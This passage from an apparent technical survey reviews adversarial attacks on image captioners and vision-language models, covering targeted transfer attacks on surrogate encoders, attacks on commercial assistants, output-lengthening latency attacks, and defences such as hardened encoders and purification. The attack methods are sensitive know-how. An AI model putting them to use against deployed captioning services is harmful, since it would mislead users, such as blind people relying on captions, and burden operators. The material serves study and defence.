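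Parekh describes the harmless words as absent from COCO's training captions, but "cake" can't be, because Show-and-Tell learned it from those captions. Still, the attack also succeeded 94% of the time with "eschew" and "embonpoint", which hardly anyone would use to describe a photo. This goes beyond the *Show-and-Fool* experiments, whose targets all came from captions the model had already generated. Parekh also argues that slang would get past filters for offensive keywords, but the success rates measure only how often BLIP generated the slang, not how often a filter missed it.

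The attack needs full access to the model, and Parekh tested it only on BLIP. With 50 test photos, a single photo changes the success rate for a word by two percentage points. Seven patches cover only 1.2% of the picture, but they may be easy to see, because CaptionFool builds on Patch-Fool, an attack on classifiers that doesn't limit how much the pixels inside a patch can change. A version that scatters the changes across the picture had to alter 20–35% of the pixels. Parekh doesn't compare the chosen patches with random ones, so it's unclear how much the attention scores help, though they added very little in AICAttack.

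### Matching features on an open model

If the target model is closed, attackers usually rely on transfer from an open model, called the surrogate. Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), set the pattern for later work with an attack known as AttackVLM. They tried two objectives, each limited to changes of 8 levels out of 255 per colour value:

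text matching: maximise f(x + δ) · g(t)

image matching: maximise f(x + δ) · f(h(t))

Here t is the target sentence, f and g are the surrogate's image and text encoders, and h is an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. Text matching moves the photo's features towards those of the sentence. Image matching first generates a picture of the sentence, then moves the photo's features towards those of that picture. Image matching resembles the feature copying of Aafaq and colleagues, but doesn't need a real target photo or, in principle, the victim's encoder.

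Text matching scored much higher than image matching on the surrogate model. With one CLIP encoder, it raised the similarity between photo and target sentence from 0.14 to 0.57, while image matching raised it only to 0.30. But image matching transferred better to all six victim models, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that text matching overfits to the surrogate.

An attacker who can send queries to the victim can then improve the result. The attack submits slightly different versions of the image and measures s, the similarity between the victim's reply and the target sentence. It estimates the gradient as

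(1/Nσ) Σₙ [s(x + σuₙ) − s(x)] uₙ

where each uₙ is a random change to the image, σ is its size and N is the number of tries. Suppose s starts at 0.40. A change that raises it to 0.42 pulls the image in its own direction, and one that lowers it to 0.39 pushes the image the opposite way, half as strongly. Zhao and colleagues used 100 tries for each of eight updates.

They scored the replies by how close their CLIP text features were to those of the target:

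| Victim | Clean photo | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

These scores are hard to interpret because a caption of the clean photo already scores about 0.4, even though it has nothing to do with the target. The paper gives no success rates. Still, transfer alone had almost no effect on LLaVA, where most of the improvement came from the queries.

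### How much the encoder matters

Zeng, Wang and colleagues argue in *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) that AttackVLM is a grey-box attack rather than a black-box one, because it uses the victim's own image encoder as the surrogate. They tested the attack with and without that encoder on ViT-GPT2, a captioner with a transformer encoder. The model's captions for clean photos had a METEOR score of 0.201 against the target sentence. The score was 0.206 after a transfer attack without the victim's encoder and 0.414 after an attack with it.

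Zeng and colleagues' own attack uses only the captioner's output. It makes random changes to the photo and collects the words the captioner writes in response. The attacker builds a target sentence from those words, then uses an evolutionary search to look for an image that produces it. The attack reached a METEOR score of 0.696.

This attack can change colour values by 25 levels on average, whereas AttackVLM can change no value by more than 8. Its target must also consist of words the captioner is already close to writing. When Zeng and colleagues left out the word-collecting step, the score fell to 0.398, slightly below the grey-box attack's score. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from choosing an easier target.

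### Fooled or controlled?

An attack meant to make a model describe a bird as a birthday cake may instead make it describe a bus. Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack* (2025), distinguish these outcomes by asking GPT-4 to compare each reply with the original caption and the target. A reply that still resembles the original caption scores 0, one unrelated to either scores 0.5, and one that matches the target's main objects scores 1.

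Their attack keeps the limit of 8 levels and uses a CLIP encoder as the surrogate. After each step, an open captioner describes the current image. The attack mixes the features of the image and this description:

F = α · f(image) + (1 − α) · g(description)

It then moves F towards the same mixture for the target and away from the one for the original photo. In one example, the open captioner at first still describes a bird in a park, then a baseball player catching a ball, and finally two boys playing baseball.

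The paper defines the targeted success rate as the average of GPT-4's scores, so a reply that is merely wrong earns half a point. This makes the rates for the larger models misleading. If h is the share of full successes and m is the share of replies that are only wrong, the reported rate is h + m/2 and the share fooled at all is h + m. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives h, which is in the last column of this table:

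| Victim | Reported targeted rate | Fooled at all | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

On this reading, the attack fooled the larger LLaVA model on about a quarter of the photos but almost never produced the target. Raising the perturbation limit from 8 levels to 32 increased that model's similarity score only from 45.8 to 46.0 out of 100.

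The judge is another source of uncertainty. The instruction for a score of 1 is to check whether the generated text is similar to the "actual generated text", presumably a slip for the target text. In Xie and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared the right sentences anyway. A language model can recognise that "a group of men playing volleyball" matches "a few guys playing beach volleyball", which BLEU would largely miss. But its score also depends on how much of a scene it requires to match, and a small change in the instructions could change the scores of many borderline cases.

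### From open models to commercial ones

Wang and colleagues report much higher rates on open models. Their attack generates several pictures of the target sentence, keeps the five that fit it best and pulls the photo's features towards all of them. It does this at several depths of the encoder as well as at the final layer, which is meant to stop the perturbation from depending on details of one surrogate's output. (The five pictures are supposed to count according to how well they fit, but with the paper's settings their weights are almost equal.)

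They used 1,000 photos for the open models and 100 for the commercial ones, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Victim | Limit per colour value | Fooled at all | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 8 | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8 | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8 | 37% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8 | 25% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 97% | 79% |
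| Gemini 2.0 | 16 | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16 | 67% | 26% |

These targeted rates can't include half points for wrong replies, because several are less than half the share fooled.

The results for the open models probably don't measure transfer to an unknown encoder. Wang and colleagues give settings for running the attack on CLIP's larger encoder and the still larger ViT-G, the types used in LLaVA and BLIP-2, which suggests that they matched the surrogate to the victim. Their retests of older attacks also suggest this, because those attacks did better than originally reported. Zhao and colleagues' image matching had raised LLaVA's similarity score from 0.388 to only 0.400, but in the retest it raised the score from 0.359 to 0.585. Chain of Attack went from a reported 12.3% on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA to 42.4% on a similar LLaVA model. Differences in the judging or the model version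 may explain part of this, but knowing the encoder is a simpler explanation.

The commercial models are a better test because their encoders are undisclosed. With a perturbation limit of 8 levels, the attack often produced a wrong description and occasionally the intended one. It worked much better with a limit of 16, but Wang and colleagues also tripled the number of steps to 300, so the higher limit may not explain all of the improvement. The larger perturbations are also easier to notice. A standard measure of how closely the picture's structure matches the original, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In one successful example, Claude 3.5 described the intended cat by a window but called the image a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering".

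GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 all have successors, so these rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. But hiding the encoder wasn't enough to prevent targeted attacks on the earlier models.

### Lower scores without control

Many recent papers attack captioning without aiming for a particular caption and report how far the caption scores fall. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on ALBEF, a model that matches images with text, and tested them on the BLIP captioner. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 2 levels. At each step, the attack combines current and past gradients using random weights to get ten possible directions, and keeps those that improve the objective.

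The attack lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 1.330 to 1.046 and its BLEU-4 score from 0.396 to 0.308, a real effect for such a small perturbation. But BLIP under attack still scored about as well as Dai, Fidler and colleagues' ordinary 2017 LSTM captioner did on clean photos, so many of its captions probably still described their pictures. The average scores don't show whether the attack slightly damaged most captions or ruined a few, and they aren't evidence that an attacker could choose the new caption.

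Success rates from other tasks can overstate the danger of such attacks to captioners. In image-text retrieval, where a model finds the caption for a photo or the photo for a caption, perturbations made on ALBEF succeeded 71% of the time on average against three other models. But Shen and colleagues also replaced a word in the text. Without that replacement, success in a test between two other models dropped from 34% to 14% in one direction and from 53% to 19% in the other. A captioner like BLIP receives only the image, so the attacker has no text to change.

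Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, investigated why perturbations lose strength on models other than the surrogate they were made on. They optimised perturbations on random noise, or on the average of all photos in a dataset, and then added them to real photos. These perturbations still fooled the surrogate, even though the images used to make them showed almost nothing. However, they lost more of their effect than perturbations made from real photos when transferred to models with a different design. Part of an ordinary gradient therefore seems to reflect quirks of the surrogate rather than the content of the picture.

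Yu and colleagues use this to clean up the main gradient. They compute a second gradient from a nearly meaningless image and remove the part of the main gradient that points in the same direction. If the main gradient is (3, 4) and the second one is (1, 0), the attack keeps (0, 4). This attack is also untargeted, so better transfer means it causes more errors but doesn't give the attacker more control over what they are.

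A competition at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference gives a less direct test. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. Teams could alter the six camera images of each scene and add text to the end of the questions. A language model judged how wrong the answers were, and the score went down if the images changed too much or the added text was long. The first round used a known model. In the second round, half the score came from a model whose identity the organisers kept secret.

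The winner of the first round finished fifth in the final ranking, and the team in eighteenth place rose to second after switching to a method designed for transfer. This suggests that success on a known model is a poor guide to success on a hidden one, though the second round also used new scenes. The best score rose from 56.8 to 76.6 when the hidden model was added, but this doesn't mean that the hidden model was easier to attack. The score counts wrong answers, so a model that often answers wrongly without any attack raises every team's score. The winning entry blurred parts of the images and drew characters across them, so its changes were far from invisible. No team had to make the models give a particular answer.

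### Making the model write too much

An attack can also aim to make the caption longer rather than change its meaning. A captioner runs its decoder once for every token (a word or word piece), so a longer caption takes more time and electricity. Someone who submits such pictures to a captioning service could slow it down for other users. NICGSlowDown (2022) introduced this attack on smaller captioners by lowering the logits of the end-of-caption token and of the words in the current caption.

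If the stop word has a probability of 0.1 at every position, the average caption is about ten words long. If a perturbation cuts that probability to 0.005, the average grows to 200 words. In practice, the stop word's probability depends on the sentence so far, and after "a dog sleeping on a sofa" it may be very hard to suppress. Disturbing the rest of the caption therefore helps the attacker too.

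Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, combine three losses, where pᵢ is the list of word probabilities at position i:

L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(stop)

L₂ = Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ uniform)

L₃ = −‖[h₁; h₂; …; h_N]‖∗

The first lowers the probability of stopping. The second pushes the probabilities towards a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely, so that the caption departs from what the model would usually write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two distributions are. The third collects the model's internal features for all N tokens in a matrix and increases its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm tends to grow as the tokens' features become more varied.

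With full access to the model, a limit of 8 levels and a maximum output of 512 tokens, the average lengths on COCO were:

| Model | Clean photo | NICGSlowDown | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 179 | 319 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 104 | 227 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 94 | 140 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 233 | 321 |

Gao and colleagues summarise this as a 7.87-fold increase, but the effect ranges from about 2-fold for InstructBLIP to 32-fold for BLIP. MiniGPT-4 took 67 seconds per picture instead of 10. On BLIP-2, the stop-word loss alone produced 119 tokens and the uniformity loss alone produced 140, so disturbing the sentence lengthened the output at least as much as suppressing the stop word.

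The longer captions are also less accurate, with the share of objects mentioned by BLIP that weren't in the photo rising from 11% to 80%. A blind user would get a very long caption in which most of the objects are invented.

Later attacks make models produce even longer outputs. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Verbose-Text Induction optimises the image and the prompt together to get more than 10,000 tokens from one query, and LingoLoop makes models repeat themselves in loops. VidDoS uses one patch for any video and makes video models write over 205 times as much text.

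All of the attacks in the table need access to the model's internals. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can instead count the tokens in the finished reply. The attack pastes coloured patches onto the picture, covering at most 5% of it, and keeps those that lead to longer replies, combining and mutating them for up to 500 rounds. A second stage makes the patches less conspicuous while checking that the reply stays long.

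On COCO, the attack made Qwen3-VL-8B write 938 tokens on average instead of about 400. InternVL3-8B's average rose from about 240 to 1,022, just under the experiment's limit of 1,024. Much of the extra text was repetition. In InternVL3's replies, the share of four-word runs that repeated an earlier one rose from 8% to 66%.

Xing and colleagues also retested the attack of Gao and colleagues. In their test, it lengthened BLIP's captions by only 4%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they restricted the attack to a small part of the picture to match their own, whereas the original could change every pixel. They also used a larger version of BLIP and always chose the most probable next word.

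The effect on commercial services was smaller. With up to 500 queries per service, replies grew by 82% on ChatGPT-5, 42% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and took about twice as long to arrive. Length can't explain all of that delay, because Claude's replies grew by only 38% but took 2.29 times as long. Hidden reasoning or server load could account for the rest.

The attack also takes a lot of computation for what it achieves. Finding suitable patches for Qwen3-VL-8B took an average of 961 queries per picture. Even if every reply during the search had been of normal length, the model would have generated nearly 400,000 tokens, while each later use of the finished picture adds about 535. An attacker would have to submit the picture more than 700 times before the extra tokens outnumbered those generated during the search. Larger models take longer to attack. Within 500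 queries, the search reached the length limit for 92% of pictures on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL but only 36% on the 32-billion-parameter model.

A service can cap the length of its replies, which limits the damage but cuts off users who need a long answer. Xing and colleagues tried two gentler measures on 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures per model. Penalising repeated words shortened the attacked replies by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3, but it changed 94 and 51 of the clean replies, respectively. Stopping the model once it began to repeat itself shortened the attacked replies by 27% and 36%, respectively, and caught only 29 and 26 of the 100 attacks.

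## How far can a captioner be made resistant?

The best-supported defence is to train the image encoder on attacked images. In a test from June 2026, perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255 cut an ordinary captioner's CIDEr score from 1.21 to 0.02, while the same captioner with an encoder trained this way still scored 0.53. Cleaning the image before captioning also stops many attacks, but the attackers in those tests often did not account for the cleaning.

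### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, S; θ) ]

For each captioned training photo, an inner loop takes a few gradient steps to find a perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible. An outer step then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed photo. The inner loop has to run again for every batch because the perturbations that fool the model change as it learns. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training.

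Most defenders harden only the image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP encoder, and their developers left its parameters unchanged. If a hardened encoder produces nearly the same features as the original on clean photos, it can replace the original in both systems without retraining the rest.

### Robust CLIP

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP's encoder so that attacked ImageNet photos still matched the names of their classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this method in *Robust CLIP*. It protects only the match with ImageNet's class names and can distort the features in other ways. It also compares features by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. For example, the features (1, 2) and (10, 20) match any text equally well but are very different inputs to a language model.

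Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. Its loss for a photo x is

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the one in training, and z is any image within the limit. Suppose the original features of a clean photo are (3, 4, 0), and the worst perturbation found moves the new encoder's features to (1, 4, 2). The loss is then 8, and training pulls the features back towards (3, 4, 0). The unperturbed photo is also within the limit, so a low loss keeps the features of clean photos in place too. The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

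The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. (These papers print CIDEr multiplied by 100.)

| Encoder | Clean | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.155 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 0.883 | 0.509 | 0.353 |
| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 1.099 | 0.536 | 0.310 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 1.024 | 0.571 | 0.409 |

The stronger FARE encoder lowers the clean score by 11%. Under attack, captions keep far more of their score than with the original encoder, but they still lose more than half of it at 4 levels. The same encoder also raised OpenFlamingo's score at 4 levels from 0.011 to 0.228.

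Forcing the model to output a chosen sentence was much harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target strings on 25 photos each, with 10,000 steps per attack. The original LLaVA produced the target every time, while LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder never did, even with perturbations of 4 levels. Zero successes in 150 attempts is good evidence that this attack rarely works at that size, though a true success rate of 2% would still be compatible with the result.

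### Starting from scratch

Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a short round of training on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet. They instead trained a CLIP-style encoder on attacked images from the start, using about 5.8 billion image samples from the web, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. With their encoder, LLaVA scored 1.201 on clean COCO photos, 1.001 under attack at 4 levels and 0.764 at 8. With FARE, it scored 1.068, 0.528 and 0.304. But their encoder is larger than FARE's, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

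Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled comparison. They used publicly available encoders trained on attacked web images and their texts, including one (L) the same size as the original CLIP encoder. Their single attack pushes the output away from one human caption. Their ensemble attack tries several human captions in turn, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the photos where it failed.

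| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Single attack, 4 levels | Single attack, 8 levels | Ensemble attack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.213 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| FARE | 1.087 | 0.672 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Web-trained, L | 1.203 | 1.023 | 0.810 | 0.531 |
| Web-trained, L, plus adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 1.128 | 1.025 | 0.841 | 0.562 |
| Web-trained, H (larger) | 1.227 | 1.097 | 0.878 | 0.572 |

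At equal size, the web-trained encoder scores about three times as high as FARE under the ensemble attack and loses almost nothing on clean photos. Further adversarial training on ImageNet labels made such encoders worse, and the larger one's score fell to 1.063 on clean photos and 0.439 under the ensemble attack. Because the web-trained encoders' features don't imitate CLIP's, as FARE's do, Malik and colleagues had to train the connecting module and tune the language model again for each one.

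Adversarial training of the whole captioner helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the average clean score on two captioning datasets fell from 1.003 to 0.548, and the score under the ensemble attack fell to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had tried the same thing and described the resulting model as "completely crashed".

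Hardening does some harm that caption scores don't measure. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photos, which matter a great deal to a blind user, fell from 43% to 31% with FARE and to 39% with the web-trained L encoder. FARE also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was in the picture.

Work continues on fine-tuning methods that need less compute, with smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average captioning score only 0.018 above FARE's at 8 levels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that fine-tuning on attacked web images with their own texts beats the older ImageNet methods, but its tests were on classification. A later paper, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), puts its hardened encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacks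 it at 2 levels, a quarter of the limit in many current attacks. LLaVA-1.5, also the main test model of Malik and colleagues, dates from 2023, so these results may not carry over to current captioners.

All these encoders also learned to resist small changes to every pixel, but that doesn't guarantee resistance to a printed patch or a natural-looking edit. Instruct2Attack's edits fooled an adversarially trained classifier that had resisted most small noise.

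### Cleaning the picture first

A service can also process each picture before captioning it, without retraining anything. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so some fine changes cancel out. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Diffusion-based purification, such as DiffPure, adds noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

Reducing the number of colour levels is the crudest method. With 4 bits per colour, only 16 levels remain, spaced 17 apart. A perturbation that changes a value from 100 to 108 disappears because both round to 102, but one that changes 108 to 116 grows from 8 to 17 because those values round to 102 and 119.

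Wang and colleagues ran their SGHA-Attack images through four such defences, including ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the picture. The share of photos that still produced the target caption was:

| Captioner | No cleaning | 4-bit colour | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
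| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Purification with DiffPure removed most of the attacker's control, but many captions were still wrong. The judge counted 37% of LLaVA's captions and 43% of BLIP-2's as fooled. DiffPure itself may have caused some of these errors, but this can't be checked because the experiment included no purified clean photos for comparison.

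The paper's label for this test, "defense-aware", is misleading because the attack as described doesn't use any of the four defences when making its perturbations. The table therefore shows how well cleaning works against an attacker who doesn't account for it, and an attacker who did should do better.

### When the attacker knows

To plan for a random defence, an attacker can average the loss over many possible outcomes, a method called expectation over transformation:

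minimise (1/K) Σₖ loss(Tₖ(x + δ))

Each Tₖ is one random version of the processing, such as a particular noise pattern or crop. The perturbation has to work on average across all of them. JPEG compression is deterministic, but its rounding step has no useful gradient, so an attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation, as Shetty and colleagues did for word choice when training their captioner.

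In the CVPR 2026 driving challenge, the organisers scored every image after JPEG encoding. Zhang and colleagues list JPEG-aware optimisation and expectation over transformation among the teams' methods. An attacker could use the same methods against a captioner.

Malik and colleagues tested a cleaning method that adds random noise to each picture before ordinary LLaVA sees it. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the range of the noise, but not the particular noise each picture would get, and averaged the loss over several noisy copies. The defence still raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, and captions for unattacked pictures got only slightly worse.

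This is a surprisingly good result for such a simple defence, but I would not rely on it yet. The paper says the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries" and recommends the noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the service processes its pictures. An attacker who averages over too few noisy copies would also get a poor gradient, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

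### Old attacks flatter new defences

*Robust CLIP* shows why a defence has to be tested with attacks made specifically against it. Perturbations made against the original LLaVA cut its score to 0.031. On the same images, LLaVA with the more robust FARE encoder scored 1.053, apparently unaffected. New perturbations made against the FARE version cut its score to 0.409, a weakness that testing on only the old images would have missed.

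Resistance also depends on how much effort goes into the attack. In tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE kept a score of 0.486 at 8 levels under the single attack but only 0.179 under the ensemble. They also retested a defence that warns the model, in the prompt, that the image may contain an attack. This had looked useful against the single attack but barely helped ordinary LLaVA against the ensemble.

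Results for targeted attacks on FARE conflict, perhaps for the same reason. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried five of their target strings on ten photos each at 8 levels, with 5,000 steps per attack, and succeeded once in 50 attempts. Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded at the same size. They used twice as many steps, but they had also retrained the FARE encoder for larger pictures, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference. At 16 levels, Wang, Xie and colleagues forced the target 65% of the time against FARE, compared with 3.3% against their own most heavily trained model.

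### Comparing captions of altered copies

A service could use cleaning to detect attacks instead of removing them. It would caption the original picture and a few cleaned copies, then flag the picture if the captions disagree. The SGHA-Attack results suggest that this could catch careless attackers. LLaVA gave the target caption for 96.4% of the attacked photos before JPEG compression and 38.1% after it, so compression changed the outcome for at least 58% of them.

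The difficulty is avoiding false alarms. The detector has to compare the captions' meanings rather than their words, and even then the captioner may describe a cluttered scene differently each time. If one picture in 10,000 carries an attack and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, it will raise about 500 false alarms for every real attack. An attacker who knows about the check can also add the compressed copy to the loss and aim for the same false caption for both versions.

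The detector may also work less well on a hardened captioner. Malik and colleagues found that in ordinary LLaVA, noise moves the features of attacked images much more than those of clean ones, a difference a detector could use. In their adversarially trained model, noise moved both about equally.

### What a guarantee would require

All the scores above come from specific attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Adversarial training has the same limitation, because the perturbation its inner loop finds isn't guaranteed to be the worst one. Certified robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the answer.

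Randomized smoothing can prove that a classifier resists small perturbations. The system labels many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm up to 0.58. This is too small to cover a change of one level (1/255) in every colour value of a 336 by 336 picture, which has an L2 norm of 2.3.

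Free-form captions are also hard to vote on, because a vote needs the same answer to come up repeatedly. A hundred noisy copies of a street photo might produce 60 different sentences, with none near a majority. A service could vote on a yes-or-no property instead, such as whether the caption mentions a weapon. This would help with screening uploads but leave the rest of the caption unprotected.

Certifying the exact caption would require proving a limit on how far any allowed perturbation can move the logits. Under greedy search, the caption could not change if the gap between each chosen word's logit and the next-highest logit were larger than the most that any allowed perturbation could change that gap. A single near-tie between "sofa" and "couch" would prevent certification, even though swapping them would be harmless. Certifying the meaning instead would allow that swap, but it would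 require an exact rule for when two sentences mean the same thing.

### Commercial services

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these defences, if any, commercial captioning services use. Wang and colleagues suggest that "proprietary defense policies" made their SGHA-Attack less effective on advanced commercial systems, but they present no evidence that such policies exist. Their attack did much worse against Claude 3.5 than against GPT-4o, which could be due to a deliberate defence or to an encoder less similar to the attacker's. The tests of hardened encoders described above used open models, so they don't show that any company has deployed one.

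## How do conditional networks edit an image from text, and what does bilinear fusion change?

An editor combines a list of features from the photo with a list from the instruction, a step called fusion. Early editors placed the lists side by side. Bilinear fusion multiplies their entries instead, so the instruction can determine which image features matter. Judging by the equations, this also seems to make the effect of a perturbation depend more on the instruction. Nobody appears to have tested that on such an editor, and the nearest evidence comes from other systems.

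### Letting each region read the instruction

The colouring system of Chen and colleagues, from the 2017 paper that defined language-based editing, divides the photo into a grid of regions and matches each region with the words that concern it. Region i has a state sᵢ, which starts out as its image features, and word j has a feature list uⱼ. The system computes

βᵢⱼ ∝ exp(sᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

ûᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ uⱼ

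where W is a learned matrix. This is soft attention over words instead of image regions, so ûᵢ is an average of the word features that favours the most relevant words.

The system then updates the region's state using ûᵢ and returns to the text for another round. After each round, a gate gives the region a probability of stopping. If that probability is 0.3 after the first round and 0.5 after the second, the region stops after exactly two rounds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Regions with complicated descriptions can therefore take more rounds than others.

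In colouring, training can use a correct answer, because the original colour photo exists. The generator's loss is

log(1 − D(E′)) + 0.01 ‖E − Y‖₁

where E holds the predicted colours, Y the real ones, and E′ is the finished picture. The first term rewards pictures that the discriminator D takes for real, and the second adds up the colour errors.

A perturbation could affect this system in two ways, because a region's features influence both its content and which words the model uses for it. If the text describes red petals and a yellow centre, for example, a perturbation might make the model rely mainly on "yellow" for a petal. The paper's experiments measure segmentation and colouring, so they don't show how large the perturbation would need to be.

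### Learning to edit without a correct answer

Most edits have no correct output image to train on. If someone asks to turn a black bird yellow, no photo exists of a yellow bird in the same pose on the same branch. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Adversarial Learning* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2017) therefore relies on a conditional GAN alone. Its encoder turns a 64 by 64 photo into a 16 by 16 grid with 512 features at each position. The network then appends the same 128 text features at every position, processes the combined grid, and decodes it into a picture.

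The discriminator sees an image together with a text and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. Training uses three kinds of pairs:

1. a real photo x with its own caption t, which should score high
2. a real photo with a mismatched caption t′, which should score low
3. an edited photo G(x, t\*) with the text t\* that guided the edit, which should also score low

The discriminator and the generator each maximise their own quantity:

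L_D = E[log D(x, t)] + E[log(1 − D(x, t′))] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, t\*), t\*))]

L_G = E[log D(G(x, t\*), t\*)]

If the three pairs score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, L_D is −0.69 and L_G is −1.20. A better edit that scored 0.6 would raise L_G to −0.51. The mismatched pair serves the same purpose as in the captioning GAN of Dai, Fidler and colleagues. Without it, training would do little to make the generator follow the text.

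Dong and colleagues argue that the choice of t\* is critical. They use "relevant" text, which describes the same kind of object as the photo but not necessarily the one shown. If t\* were always the photo's own caption, the generator could succeed by returning the photo unchanged, and if it were always a mismatched caption, the generator would learn to draw what the text describes and ignore the photo. They therefore mixed matching and mismatched captions. Even the mismatched ones are relevant, because every caption in their bird dataset describes a bird and every caption in their flower dataset describes a flower.

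The second half of that argument looks too strong. *Bilinear Representation for Language-Based Image Editing Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) built on this design and took both t′ and t\* from the captions of other images. By Dong and colleagues' reasoning, the resulting editor should have ignored the source photo, but the paper's examples show edits that follow it.

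None of the terms compares the edited picture with the source. What preserves the background is mostly the design of the generator, which includes shortcuts that make it easy to pass image features through unchanged. To check how well this worked, Dong and colleagues had ten people rank the outputs of three systems from 1 (best) to 3. The baseline was an older method that first finds the generator input that would produce something like the photo. On birds, the average ranks were:

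| Criterion | Older method | Dong and colleagues | With pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pose | 2.87 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Keeps the background | 2.68 | 1.93 | 1.39 |
| Matches the text and looks real | 2.11 | 1.94 | 1.95 |

The new editor preserved the photo much better but followed the text only slightly better. The pretrained encoder, a public classification network called VGG, helped most with backgrounds. Dong and colleagues kept its parameters fixed, as Mao and colleagues did later, so an attacker who downloads VGG can compute the exact image features that these editors receive. The feature-copying attack of Aafaq and colleagues on captioners needed only this kind of access to the image encoder.

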